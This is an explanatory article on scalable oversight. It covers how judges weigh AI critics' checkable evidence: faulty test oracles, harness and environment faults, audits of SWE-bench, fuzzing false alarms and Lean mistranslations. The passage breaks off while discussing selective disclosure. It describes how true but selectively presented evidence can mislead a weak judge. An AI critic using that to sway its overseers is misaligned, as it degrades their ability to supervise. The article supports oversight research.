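# Misleading checkable evidence and misjudged severity in AI critiques

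## What does it mean for an AI critique to carry checkable evidence?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully assess. The work may be too long to read, like a large code base, or too specialised, like a proof that only a few mathematicians could follow. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes the aim as keeping human evaluation effective even when direct checking is too difficult or costly for experts. A common proposal is to have a second AI system, the critic, look for flaws in the work of the first, the policy, and report them. The judge reads the critique and decides what to do about the work. The judge may be a person or another model, often one weaker than the policy.

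Software companies already work this way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. The reason they give is that AI systems write more code than people can carefully review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify them to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A person still approves the change, but may know little about the code beyond what the critique contains.

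### The early work on critics

The first critiques were plain prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Hired labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques to read. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. To check whether labelers were just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers included summaries in which a writer had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the labelers' critiques and considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were not mostly invalid.

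The experiment was based on the hope that finding flaws is easier than verifying correctness, and that confirming a flaw someone else has found is easier still. Saunders and colleagues give the example of code, where verifying a bug takes less work than finding one. They also draw an analogy with the class of problems that complexity theory calls NP, where a solution may be very hard to find, but a checker with modest computing power can confirm it quickly. If flaws are similar, a person who could never have found a flaw can still supervise a model that searches for it. Proposals for debate between AIs rest on the same hope.

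This work is now dated. It used models of the GPT-3 generation, and Saunders and colleagues say the summaries were not hard for people to judge. OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a critic for code. Trębacz and colleagues say it shaped their methods but describe it as unsuitable for deployment.

Some of the worries Saunders and colleagues raised in 2022 still apply, though the models they studied are dated. Labelers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. With assistance, they found more flaws of every grade, but the biggest increase was in minor ones, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the critiques were nitpicks, meaning correct complaints too small to affect any decision. They also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. They do not think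 evaluation is always easier than generation, since a critique of a plan to solve climate change may depend on economic questions as hard as the plan itself.

### Evidence that a judge can run

An AI critique carries checkable evidence when it includes something the judge can confirm by a mechanical step, such as a test that fails or an input that crashes the program. A judge who cannot read the code can still run the test and look at the result. Checkable evidence is an attempt to get around two problems with prose critiques. A judge has to follow a prose critique to believe it, but critics are used because the judge might not be able to follow the work itself. Critics also sometimes invent problems, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls them imperfect aids to supervision.

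Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build the idea into their definition of a critique. For them a critique is a claim together with a witness, an object that certifies an error and that a verifier can check by looking at a small part of the answer. Certifying a 50-page proof may be hopeless, while checking whether one step follows from the previous one is often manageable. They write the check as

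$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}$$

where the verifier V examines a witness w against an answer a to a question q, within a budget B. They also require V to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. Given soundness, an upheld witness establishes that the answer is wrong. If no witness turns up, the answer has survived the critics so far and may still be wrong.

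That definition depends heavily on soundness. A judge who only runs tests is not sound, because an incorrect test fails as reliably as a correct one.

Still, evidence of this kind can help a weak judge a great deal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked older or smaller models to accept or reject patches (proposed changes to the code) that a GPT-5.4 coding agent had written for reported issues in ten open-source Python projects. When GPT-4.1 saw organised but unchecked notes, including guesses about what the patch might have left out, it rejected 69% of the defective patches but also 62% of the acceptable ones. When it saw the results of the projects' official tests, it judged all 122 cases correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, rejected 75% of the acceptable patches when it saw the notes. With the test results it rejected none of them and caught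 98% of the defective patches. Five of the six reviewing models improved at both catching defective patches and accepting good ones.

The official tests also defined which patches counted as defective, so the second condition nearly gives the reviewer the answer, and Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The result does show that a weak judge can use a decisive check when one exists. In ordinary use there is no official test for the new behaviour, so the critic has to write its own.

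### Three questions, in order

A judge who receives such evidence has three questions to answer:

1. Reproduction: does the test fail, or the crash occur, when the judge tries it?
2. Validity: does the failure show a flaw in the work, and not in the test?
3. Severity: how much should the flaw count in the decision the judge has to make?

The order matters because a flaw has to exist before its severity can be judged. Running the evidence shows only whether the critic's reported output can be reproduced. This is useful because, if it can, the critic didn't make it up. But a FAILED result means only that the program's behaviour differed from what the test required, so someone still has to check whether the test required the right thing.

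Guo and colleagues measured how often a reproducible test failure means that a patch is defective. They had a model write a test for each issue, and kept the test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. When a test also failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. In the other 18%, the judge would have seen a reproducible failure of a patch that passed every official test. A failure can sway a judge even when it is irrelevant. In a small trial during development, an execution error unrelated to the patch led the reviewing model to reject four out of five correct patches.

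Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies score judges on a yes-or-no verdict, because accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive. Without those labels, nobody can tell whether a judge who rejects flawed work found the real problem or was persuaded by a specious argument that happened to lead to the right verdict. So they assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts checked the solutions and, for most of the material, marked or described the errors.

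In the 2026 version of their work, Recchia and colleagues gave models a Python program and an argument about whether the program was correct. The best model scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect, at recognising whether the argument had reached the right verdict. They then asked models and human experts to find the flaw in arguments that reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. The best model, from the 2025 generation, succeeded 40% of the time and the experts 26%. The experts agreed with one another so little that some of the difficulty probably lies in the task. Even so, a correct verdict was poor evidence that anyone had understood the flaw. The datasets are less useful for studying severity, because they concentrate on errors bad enough to make the final answer wrong.

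Even in mathematics, judging a critique can involve judging its severity. Marro and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and needed a separate outcome for claims that were technically correct but concerned very minor matters, such as inconsistent notation. They counted these claims as rejected critiques. In their experiment, weak models such as GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the human adjudicators, all of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, so these judgments may require less understanding than one would think. But the automated judges upheld 566 claims and rejected only 10, so there are few correct but trivial complaints to learn from.

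Trębacz and colleagues put the judge's problem into a formula. They want their reviewer to make comments that maximise

$$pS - K - (1 - p)F$$

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that a correct comment saves, K is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. A failing test can raise the probability that the comment is correct, and it makes checking cheaper. It does nothing to establish how large the saving is, and the saving is where severity enters. The formula can come out negative for a comment that is perfectly true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

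### A billing module and three failing tests

Suppose an AI system writes a billing module that splits bills among payers and charges their cards. A critic reviews the module and supplies three tests. The judge runs them, and each one prints FAILED.

- Test A splits a bill of 1,000 cents three ways and expects 333, 333 and 333. The module returns 334, 333 and 333.
- Test B splits a bill among zero payers. The module crashes.
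- Test C lets a charge time out and then retries it. The module bills the customer twice.

All three failures reproduce. A judge who stops there has three confirmed reports and no way to rank them.

Test A is wrong. The module's specification gives the leftover cent to the first payer, so 334, 333 and 333 is the correct output. The judge has to read the specification to know this, because it is the test oracle here, the source that determines what a test's correct output should be. Common sense shows that a cent is missing, since three times 333 is 999, but not where it belongs, and real software handles it differently. The library *go money* splits a pound into 34, 33 and 33 pence. Another library, which zarpay's *splitting and allocation* documents, returns equal shares and lists the remainder separately, on the ground that quietly giving it to the first recipients "hides a business decision".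 Under a specification like that, three shares of 333 would be right and the module would be wrong, even though the test and its printout would be the same.

Test B shows a real crash caused by the module. (If the specification had required at least one payer, even this would be open to dispute, because the test would be breaking the rules for using the module.) To assess how serious the crash is, the judge has to look at the callers, the other parts of the program that use the module to split a bill. Every existing caller first makes sure that there is at least one payer, so zero payers is an edge case that no customer can trigger today. Someone should probably add a line of code to handle it, but hardly anyone would delay a release for it.

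Test C is the one to worry about. Timeouts are routine on a network, and when a connection drops during a charge, the module can't immediately determine whether the money moved. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers who use the company's payment service, advises treating the outcome of a server error as indeterminate, because the operation may have taken effect despite the error. A module that simply charges again will eventually bill someone twice. To see why this is worse than Test B, the judge needs to know that timeouts happen in normal operation, that the module retries after them, and that the second charge takes real money.

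Triage sorts reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are. Here it puts C first and B far behind, and it rejects A. That ranking depends on facts about the rest of the system, and a single new fact can change it. If a colleague adds a feature that lets people leave a shared bill, and the last payer leaves, the new caller passes zero to the module. The crash in Test B then happens in live billing.

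Or suppose that the payment processor removes duplicate charges. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains the usual technique, which is to build the service so that a client can send the same request any number of times and the charge happens only once. If the real processor has that protection but Test C ran against a simulated one without it, customers may never pay twice, and Test C drops below Test B. Stripe recognises a repeated request by a key that the client attaches to it, and may discard the key once it is at least 24 hours old. Reusing a discarded key produces a new charge. The judge therefore still needs to check that the module sends the same key with every retry and does not wait too long before retrying, because the protection fails otherwise.

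## When does a failing test show that the test is wrong?

Test A for the billing module failed although the module was right, and nothing in the printout gave that away. The reason is a matter of logic. For a test to pass, the work has to be correct, but three other things have to be in order as well: the test oracle, which supplies the expected output; the harness, which calls the program and feeds it inputs; and the environment, meaning the operating system, the installed versions of other software and so on. Write W, O, H and E for the claims that the work, the oracle, the harness and the environment are in order. Together they predict a pass:

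$$W \land O \land H \land E \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pass}$$

A failure therefore shows that at least one of the four claims is false, without showing which:

$$\text{fail} \;\Rightarrow\; \lnot W \lor \lnot O \lor \lnot H \lor \lnot E$$

The critic reports that W is false. To conclude this from the failure, the judge needs independent reason to believe the other three.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. One of his examples was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's followers had predicted the opposite, and many people took the result to refute the idea that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that it refuted only the whole group of assumptions behind the prediction,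 and that one could in principle keep the particles and give up another assumption. He thought physicists settle such cases by "good sense", which comes from knowing the field.

Swapping parts is easier in software than in physics, so a judge can run the same test on a fresh machine or on a different program that does the same job. If a program that everyone trusts also fails, the test is almost certainly at fault. However, a judge who already had a trusted program for the task would have little need for the critic.

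### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is software testers' name for the difficulty of determining a program's correct output. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a survey of 178 publications, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) divide a test into a prefix, which sets up the situation and calls the program, and an oracle, which checks the result. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might pass in 3 and 7, and the oracle would check that the result is 7. The correct answer is obvious in that case, but if the program calculates income tax for a couple who moved abroad in June, someone has to do the program's calculation by other means to know the right answer.

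Copying the expected output from what the program currently prints produces a test that catches later changes but treats existing mistakes as correct. Comparing several programs is a better option. Chu and colleagues describe one system that runs the same tests on two versions of a library for reading data files, and another that generates variants of the program and looks for disagreements. This avoids having to predict the output directly, but a disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong, and a mistake that all of them share goes undetected.

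Hardly any specification requires a program to crash, so crashes seem to avoid this problem, which is partly why they look like such good evidence. But whether a crash reveals a bug in the program still depends on whether the harness called the program properly, as the fuzzing results below show.

Chu and colleagues find that many systems now feed compiler errors and execution results back to the model so that it can repair its tests. This gets the tests to run, but determining whether their oracles are correct remains an open problem. Agreement with a reference answer written by someone else doesn't establish that they are.

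### Four faults

The simplest fault in a test is a wrong expected output. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, use the example of a function that returns the next palindrome after a given number. For 120 the answer is 121, so if a critic writes a test that requires 122, every correct program will fail it.

A test may also enforce a requirement that nobody stated. This has happened in SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects and then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, in which a user wanted pylint's diagrams to show type information. The project's own fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden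 tests import but the task description never mentions. A solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams, even if it solves the user's problem.

The third fault is a harness that breaks the rules for using the program under test. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video-encoding library libaom. The library accepts images in several formats, including I420, which stores colour at reduced resolution, and I444, which stores it in full and needs more memory. An AI-written harness used the random input to select one of these two formats but always allocated only as much memory as I420 needs. Whenever the input selected I444, the encoder read past the end of the memory and crashed. The error report pointed to a function several layers down inside the library, where a real bug might well have been, and an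 earlier AI bug-finding system classified the crash as a real bug.

Finally, the environment may be broken. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or the version of Python. Suppose a test requires a program to save its output under `reports/june.csv`. A correct program passes on Linux but fails on Windows if it writes the path with a backslash there, as it may. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, found that existing AI pipelines could not tell errors in a harness from errors in the build configuration, the settings that turn source code into a running program. The models kept rewriting harnesses to fix a fault that was elsewhere. In more than 10 of 56 harnesses, the model had made up function definitions to get the code to compile, so a failure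 in one of those harnesses may come from code that isn't in the project.

### How often models predict the wrong output

Prasad and colleagues measured the first fault directly. They gave language models a description of a programming task and asked for tests, each with an input and an expected output. Their hardest set contained 170 faulty programs that already passed between 50% and 95% of the existing tests, so the remaining bugs were subtle. They used three measures:

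- Attack rate: how often the input exposes the bug, meaning that the faulty program and a correct reference program give different outputs.
- Output accuracy: how often the expected output in the test matches that of the reference program.
- The joint rate: how often a test does both.

Each model wrote tests in two ways. In the "random" condition it saw only the task description. In the "prompted" condition it also saw the faulty program and tried to break it, which is much closer to what a critic does.

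| Model | Attack rate, random → prompted | Output accuracy, random → prompted | Joint rate, random → prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 21.8% → 40.6% | 39.8% → 26.9% | 9.0% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% → 39.8% | 57.3% → 40.8% | 13.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.3% → 52.0% | 47.3% → 48.4% | 11.4% → 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.3% → 54.3% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 17.8% → 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% → 54.5% | 57.3% → 60.4% | 17.3% → 33.3% |

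Small models face a clear trade-off between finding inputs that break a program and predicting the correct output. When Qwen2.5 7B tried to break the program, its attack rate rose by 13.5 points but its output accuracy fell by 16.5, so the number of useful tests it produced barely increased. Prasad and colleagues' explanation is that inputs that expose subtle bugs tend to be edge cases, where the right answer is hardest to predict.

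Among the larger models, DeepSeek V3 lost only a little accuracy, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B slightly improved. So it seems that capable models can mostly overcome the trade-off, and all of these models date from 2024. Still, about 40% of GPT-4o's prompted tests had the wrong expected output.

When GPT-4o's input exposed the bug, its expected output was right about 61% of the time (its joint rate divided by its attack rate). In most of the other cases, the faulty program would still fail the test, so the judge would be right to reject it. But anyone who then tried to make the program pass that test would be working toward a wrong output.

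Prasad and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, UTGen, trains a model to produce revealing inputs together with correct outputs, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B's joint rate from 14.7% to 20.2%. The second is voting, which asks the model for the expected output eight times and keeps the test only if more than half of the answers agree. When the tests guided automatic repairs on a broader set of 325 faulty programs, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% with voting and 26.2% without it. Voting cannot help when the model makes the same mistake in most of its answers.

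### Two audits of human-written tests

Tests written by people have similar faults, and the best evidence comes from SWE-bench. Professional developers wrote its tests when they repaired the projects, and their own solutions passed them. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and an additional team checked every issue they raised. They found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138:

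- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. These insist on details of one particular solution, like the function name in the pylint case.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they check for behaviour the task description never asked for. In one case the original repair to a mathematics library fixed three separate issues and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- 5.1% had other faults.

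OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% found faulty is a poor estimate for the benchmark as a whole. Still, that is about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of a benchmark that experts had already cleaned was faulty. The 59.4% figure is arguably more relevant to a judge, because a judge also mostly examines tests that have just failed.

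Passing a faulty test can be a bad sign, because the model may have relied on its memory of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that memory could have written equally good code and failed.

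OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

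The faults fell into four main groups: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforce, tests that checked too little, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little let incomplete work pass rather than rejecting correct work, so the 30% is not a rate of false alarms. The engineers named such tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. A broken task can still be passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken and models pass 80%, at least a tenth of the tasks are both broken and passed. The 30% estimate may also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

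OpenAI gives a sensible explanation for this. Developers write the tests in a code change to confirm that particular change and have no reason to allow for every other solution. An AI critic that bases its tests on one solution could easily fail to allow for others too.

### Better work makes a failure less convincing

Even a small rate of faulty tests can account for a large share of failures. Let a be the share of solutions that are correct, and let f be the chance that a test rejects a correct solution. Suppose, generously, that every wrong solution fails. Then wrong solutions contribute a share 1 − a of failures, correct ones contribute af, and the share of failures that are false alarms is

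$$\frac{af}{(1-a)+af}$$

Suppose the tests fail every incorrect solution and also f = 5% of correct ones. If half of the solutions are correct, the share of failures that come from correct solutions is 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%, so the judge can more or less trust a failure. If 95% are correct, the share is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 49%, so a failing solution is almost as likely to be correct as incorrect, even though the tests are the same.

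| Share of correct solutions | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 16% | 49% | 79% |
| 99% | 50% | 83% | 95% |

As a policy improves, a failing test is more likely to mean that the test is wrong. To keep false alarms at a fixed share of failures, the tests have to improve roughly as fast as the policy's error rate falls. The 18% share of false failures that Guo and colleagues measured depends on their mixture of good and bad patches. With the same tests, the share would be higher for a coding agent that made fewer mistakes.

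More realistically, tests might catch only half of the wrong solutions, which raises the 49% to 66%. A critic also usually runs many tests and reports the ones that fail. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of rejecting correct work, a correct solution has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The true figure would probably be lower because tests by the same critic are not independent, but a judge who sees only the failure and not the 19 passes still lacks important evidence.

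*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) reports a result close to the extreme case. Master's students had an hour to write tests for a Java library with 37 planted defects, and they could use language models. When the researchers ran all the tests on a version without the planted defects, 158 failed. A researcher inspected each failing test and found that only three had exposed a real defect, one that nobody had known about. The other 98% were false alarms, and many of them contradicted the library's documentation.

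The 30 students who used language models wrote 1,780 tests, of which 153 (8.6%) wrongly failed on the clean version. That is close to the 10% rate for students working by hand in an earlier experiment. The students with language models found more defects on average (6.5 against 3.7), but they also raised more false alarms per person (5.1 against 2.7), mainly because they wrote many more tests.

### False crashes in fuzzing

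Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for it to crash. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so fuzzing one requires a harness that turns the random input into function calls. Language models can now write these harnesses in bulk.

Lyu and colleagues ran their own system, FuzzAgent, and three earlier ones on widely used C and C++ libraries, using the same language model for all four. They removed duplicates from the crashes that each system classified as library bugs, then checked the rest by hand.

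| System | Reported as library bugs | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.38% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.68% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.09% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.31% |

All of these crashes had happened, so reproducing them would not have helped a judge decide whether the library or the harness was at fault. Part of the result is probably due to a low base rate of bugs in the libraries. Many of them have been fuzzed for years, and the existing hand-written harnesses found no new bugs in the same experiment. When few bugs are left to find, most crashes will come from the harnesses.

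Lyu and colleagues were comparing their own system with its rivals, and the rivals' numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* that PromeFuzz's developers reported that 89.7% of its findings were real after a different language model had filtered them. That is far higher than 0.32%, which suggests that anyone quoting a false-alarm rate for a tool should also name the model and the libraries used.

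FuzzAgent sorts crashes after they happen. Sheng and colleagues try to catch bad harnesses beforehand, with a system called QuartetFuzz that applies four checks:

1. The harness must have no bugs of its own. The formal version concerns a run of many inputs. If none of the library calls crashes when replayed alone in a fresh process, but the whole run crashes, the harness is to blame. It may have left data behind from an earlier input, for instance.
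2. The harness must follow the library's rules of use. Many functions require the caller to initialise something first, build the arguments in a certain way, or release memory afterwards. An AI agent collects these rules from the source code and has to give a file and line for each.
3. The harness should go through the library's public functions. Internal functions often rely on checks that the public ones have already made, so a crash counts only if some harness that uses public functions alone could cause it at the same place.
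4. The harness should start from a function that actually reaches the code of interest, and that code should contain operations that could corrupt memory. This is more about whether the test is worth running than about false alarms.

The agent applies the first two checks by reading its own harness, picking the rules it seems most likely to have broken, and writing inputs to expose each mistake. Sheng and colleagues admit that no program can fully decide the formal definitions and that their checks only approximate them.

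QuartetFuzz produced 81 crashes on 23 projects. It attributed 44 of them to the harness, so even under this regime more than half of the crashes initially came from the test. The remaining 37, plus five from a follow-up with better inputs, led to 42 bug reports. Maintainers have fixed or confirmed 29 of these and rejected two, and 11 are still unanswered. The false-alarm rate is therefore 4.8% of all reports, or 6.5% of those answered so far.

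They also used the first two checks to audit 586 human-written harnesses already in production, many of which had been running for years. They found 53 violations, of which maintainers have confirmed 45 and fixed 35. Fourteen of the violations had been causing false crashes, and in two cases the faulty harness had been hiding a real bug. After the researchers corrected the order of calls in a harness for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it exposed a memory error that had been there for more than 25 years.

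### Refuting the wrong conjecture

The same problem can arise in mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. If Lean accepts a disproof of a statement, the statement is false. But someone first has to translate the conjecture into Lean, and this translation, which serves as the oracle, may not match what the mathematician meant.

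*Maestro* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing formal proofs, documents a case from the 2017 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The problem concerns a power series

$$f(x) = \sum_n c_n x^n$$

in which every coefficient is 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. A benchmark had rendered the conclusion in Lean as `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies the function before it divides, so it reads this as f(1)/2. Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2. The series therefore diverges at x = 1, and by convention Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0. Half of 0 is 0, which is rational. The formal statement is false, the computer-checked refutation is flawless, and the theorem the examiners had in mind is still true. An extra pair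 of brackets fixes it.

This was a competition problem with a known answer, so the error was unlikely to mislead anyone for long. It was one of 22 benchmark statements that Maestro refuted, and most of the others were also translation errors. In at least one case, though, the claim was already wrong in the research paper it came from. Lean's check of a refutation doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

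Mistakes in the formal statement of an open conjecture are harder to notice because nobody knows the answer in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7,500 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers regularly let automated provers try to prove or disprove them, and when they inspect the results they mostly find faulty Lean statements. They have fixed 291 so far. Over 80% of these were translation mistakes, but sometimes the original text was at fault. One problem posed by Paul Erdős needed several conditions that the informal version had left out.

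A correct proof can also miss the intended question in a subtler way. Erdős problem 125 asks about the density of a certain set of whole numbers, and density has several definitions. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that their AI agent found a proof under one definition. The problem's wording then changed to specify another, and the agent settled that version too.

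When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample refuted that statement. People had written and checked the statement before anyone had a counterexample, so they could not have tailored it to one. A judge of software could similarly require agreement on the expected behaviour before the critic looks for failures. This would rule out a test tailored to the failure, but the agreed behaviour could still contain an honest mistake.

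### What the judge has to know

The judge needs the least understanding to identify environment faults. They can rerun the test on a clean machine with the right software versions, and if the failure goes away, the work was probably not the cause.

To rule out a faulty harness, the judge has to know the rules for using the program and whether this run followed them. Lyu and colleagues sorted PromeFuzz's 315 false alarms by cause. In 239, the decisive fact was visible only while the program was running, such as which image format the random input had selected. In another 55, the system had not retrieved the relevant rule. The model had enough evidence but misread it in only 21. This is why FuzzAgent pauses the program at the crash, reads the values from memory and then looks for the rule that applies to them. AI can take over some of this work. A newer model correctly reclassified 14 of 20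 false alarms that FuzzAgent had let through and the researchers had later caught by hand.

The oracle is harder to check, because the judge needs to know what the work was supposed to do, and sometimes nobody has written that down. Six of FuzzAgent's reports passed the researchers' own review, but the maintainers later rejected them. One reported that libvpx, another video library, ran out of memory on an extremely large image. The maintainers closed the report because the format permits images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they regarded the memory use as expected. A judge could have learned this only by asking them, since it wasn't clear from the crash or the documentation.

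## How can a true counterexample give a false picture?

Suppose an AI system has written a program that reads the total from scanned invoices, and a critic shows the judge three invoices that the program gets wrong. The judge has confirmed that the expected totals are right, the harness follows the rules, and the failures recur on a clean machine, so the test is not at fault. The judge sees three failures out of three, but the critic tried 10,000 invoices and the program failed on only 0.03% of them.

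Nothing in this critique is false. Whether it misleads depends on what the judge wants to know. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as "the program reads every invoice correctly". It doesn't refute a claim about typical use, such as "the program reads at least 99.9% of invoices correctly". In symbols, the two claims are

$$\forall x:\ \text{correct}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{correct}(x)] \geq 0.999$$

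where x is an input and D is the distribution of inputs in normal use. If the 10,000 invoices were a random sample from D, the full results actually support the 99.9% claim, since the true failure rate probably lies between 0.006% and 0.09% (a 95% confidence interval). The trouble is that "the program works" can mean either claim. A judge can watch the critic refute the universal one and then reject the program as if it failed most of the time.

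Sometimes the universal claim is the one that matters. If a program must never show one customer's invoices to another, a low failure rate on random inputs doesn't make it safe, because an attacker can pick the input that fails and use it every time. Even with a low failure rate, a company that processes a million invoices a day would get about 300 wrong totals daily from this program.

The rate is also only as reliable as the sample. A critic that makes up its own invoices and concentrates on strange ones will usually overstate the failure rate in normal use. It could also understate the rate if it never tries the layout that the company's largest supplier uses.

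### Counterexamples to a step and to the theorem

In mathematics most claims are universal, so one might expect a valid counterexample to settle the matter. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, showed that it depends on what the counterexample refutes. He wrote the work as a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

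For a proof, the teacher imagines the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle, and removes the triangles one at a time. The teacher claims that removing a triangle always takes away its face and either one edge, or two edges and a vertex. Either way V − E + F stays the same, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face that was cut out makes 2.

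A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away no edges or vertices. This refutes a step of the proof, even for a cube, but a cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls it a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma without necessarily refuting the theorem. The teacher repairs the step by removing only boundary triangles, but the same pupil finds an order of removal in which that fails too, so the teacher has to repair it again.

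Another pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 4. Lakatos calls this a global counterexample, because it refutes the theorem itself.

When a critic finds a false step in a long proof, a judge grading the proof should mark it down, but a judge who wants to know whether the theorem is true learns much less from the error. Similarly, the crash in Test B, where the billing module split a bill among zero payers, refutes the claim that the splitting function handles any number of payers, but not the claim that customers receive correct bills, because no existing caller passes zero.

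Even a global counterexample may not end the argument. One of Lakatos's pupils calls the hollow cube a "monster" rather than a polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Others produce new monsters and he changes the definition again, until a classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. Sometimes, though, a restriction is reasonable. Currie, writing about Lakatos, describes global counterexamples that contradict none of a proof's stated premises. Such a proof relied on a hidden premise, and the remedy is to state it as a condition of the theorem.

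A developer who adds "requires at least one payer" to a specification is doing the same thing. The addition may be an honest statement of what the program was always for, or an excuse for a bug. Maintainers have to decide between the two when a bug report depends on an unlikely combination of options, as some reports to the data-transfer tool curl have. So calling a failure an edge case can mislead a judge as much as hiding the 9,997 successes.

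### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied speakers who can't lie but can choose what to show. In the model that Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a persuasion game, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product. He earns more the more the buyer purchases. He may conceal data but can't misreport them, reporting costs nothing, and the buyer can tell whenever he is holding something back. Milgrom proves that in every equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the buyer's decision. (He uses a notion of equilibrium in which the buyer can't simply resolve to ignore informative reports.)

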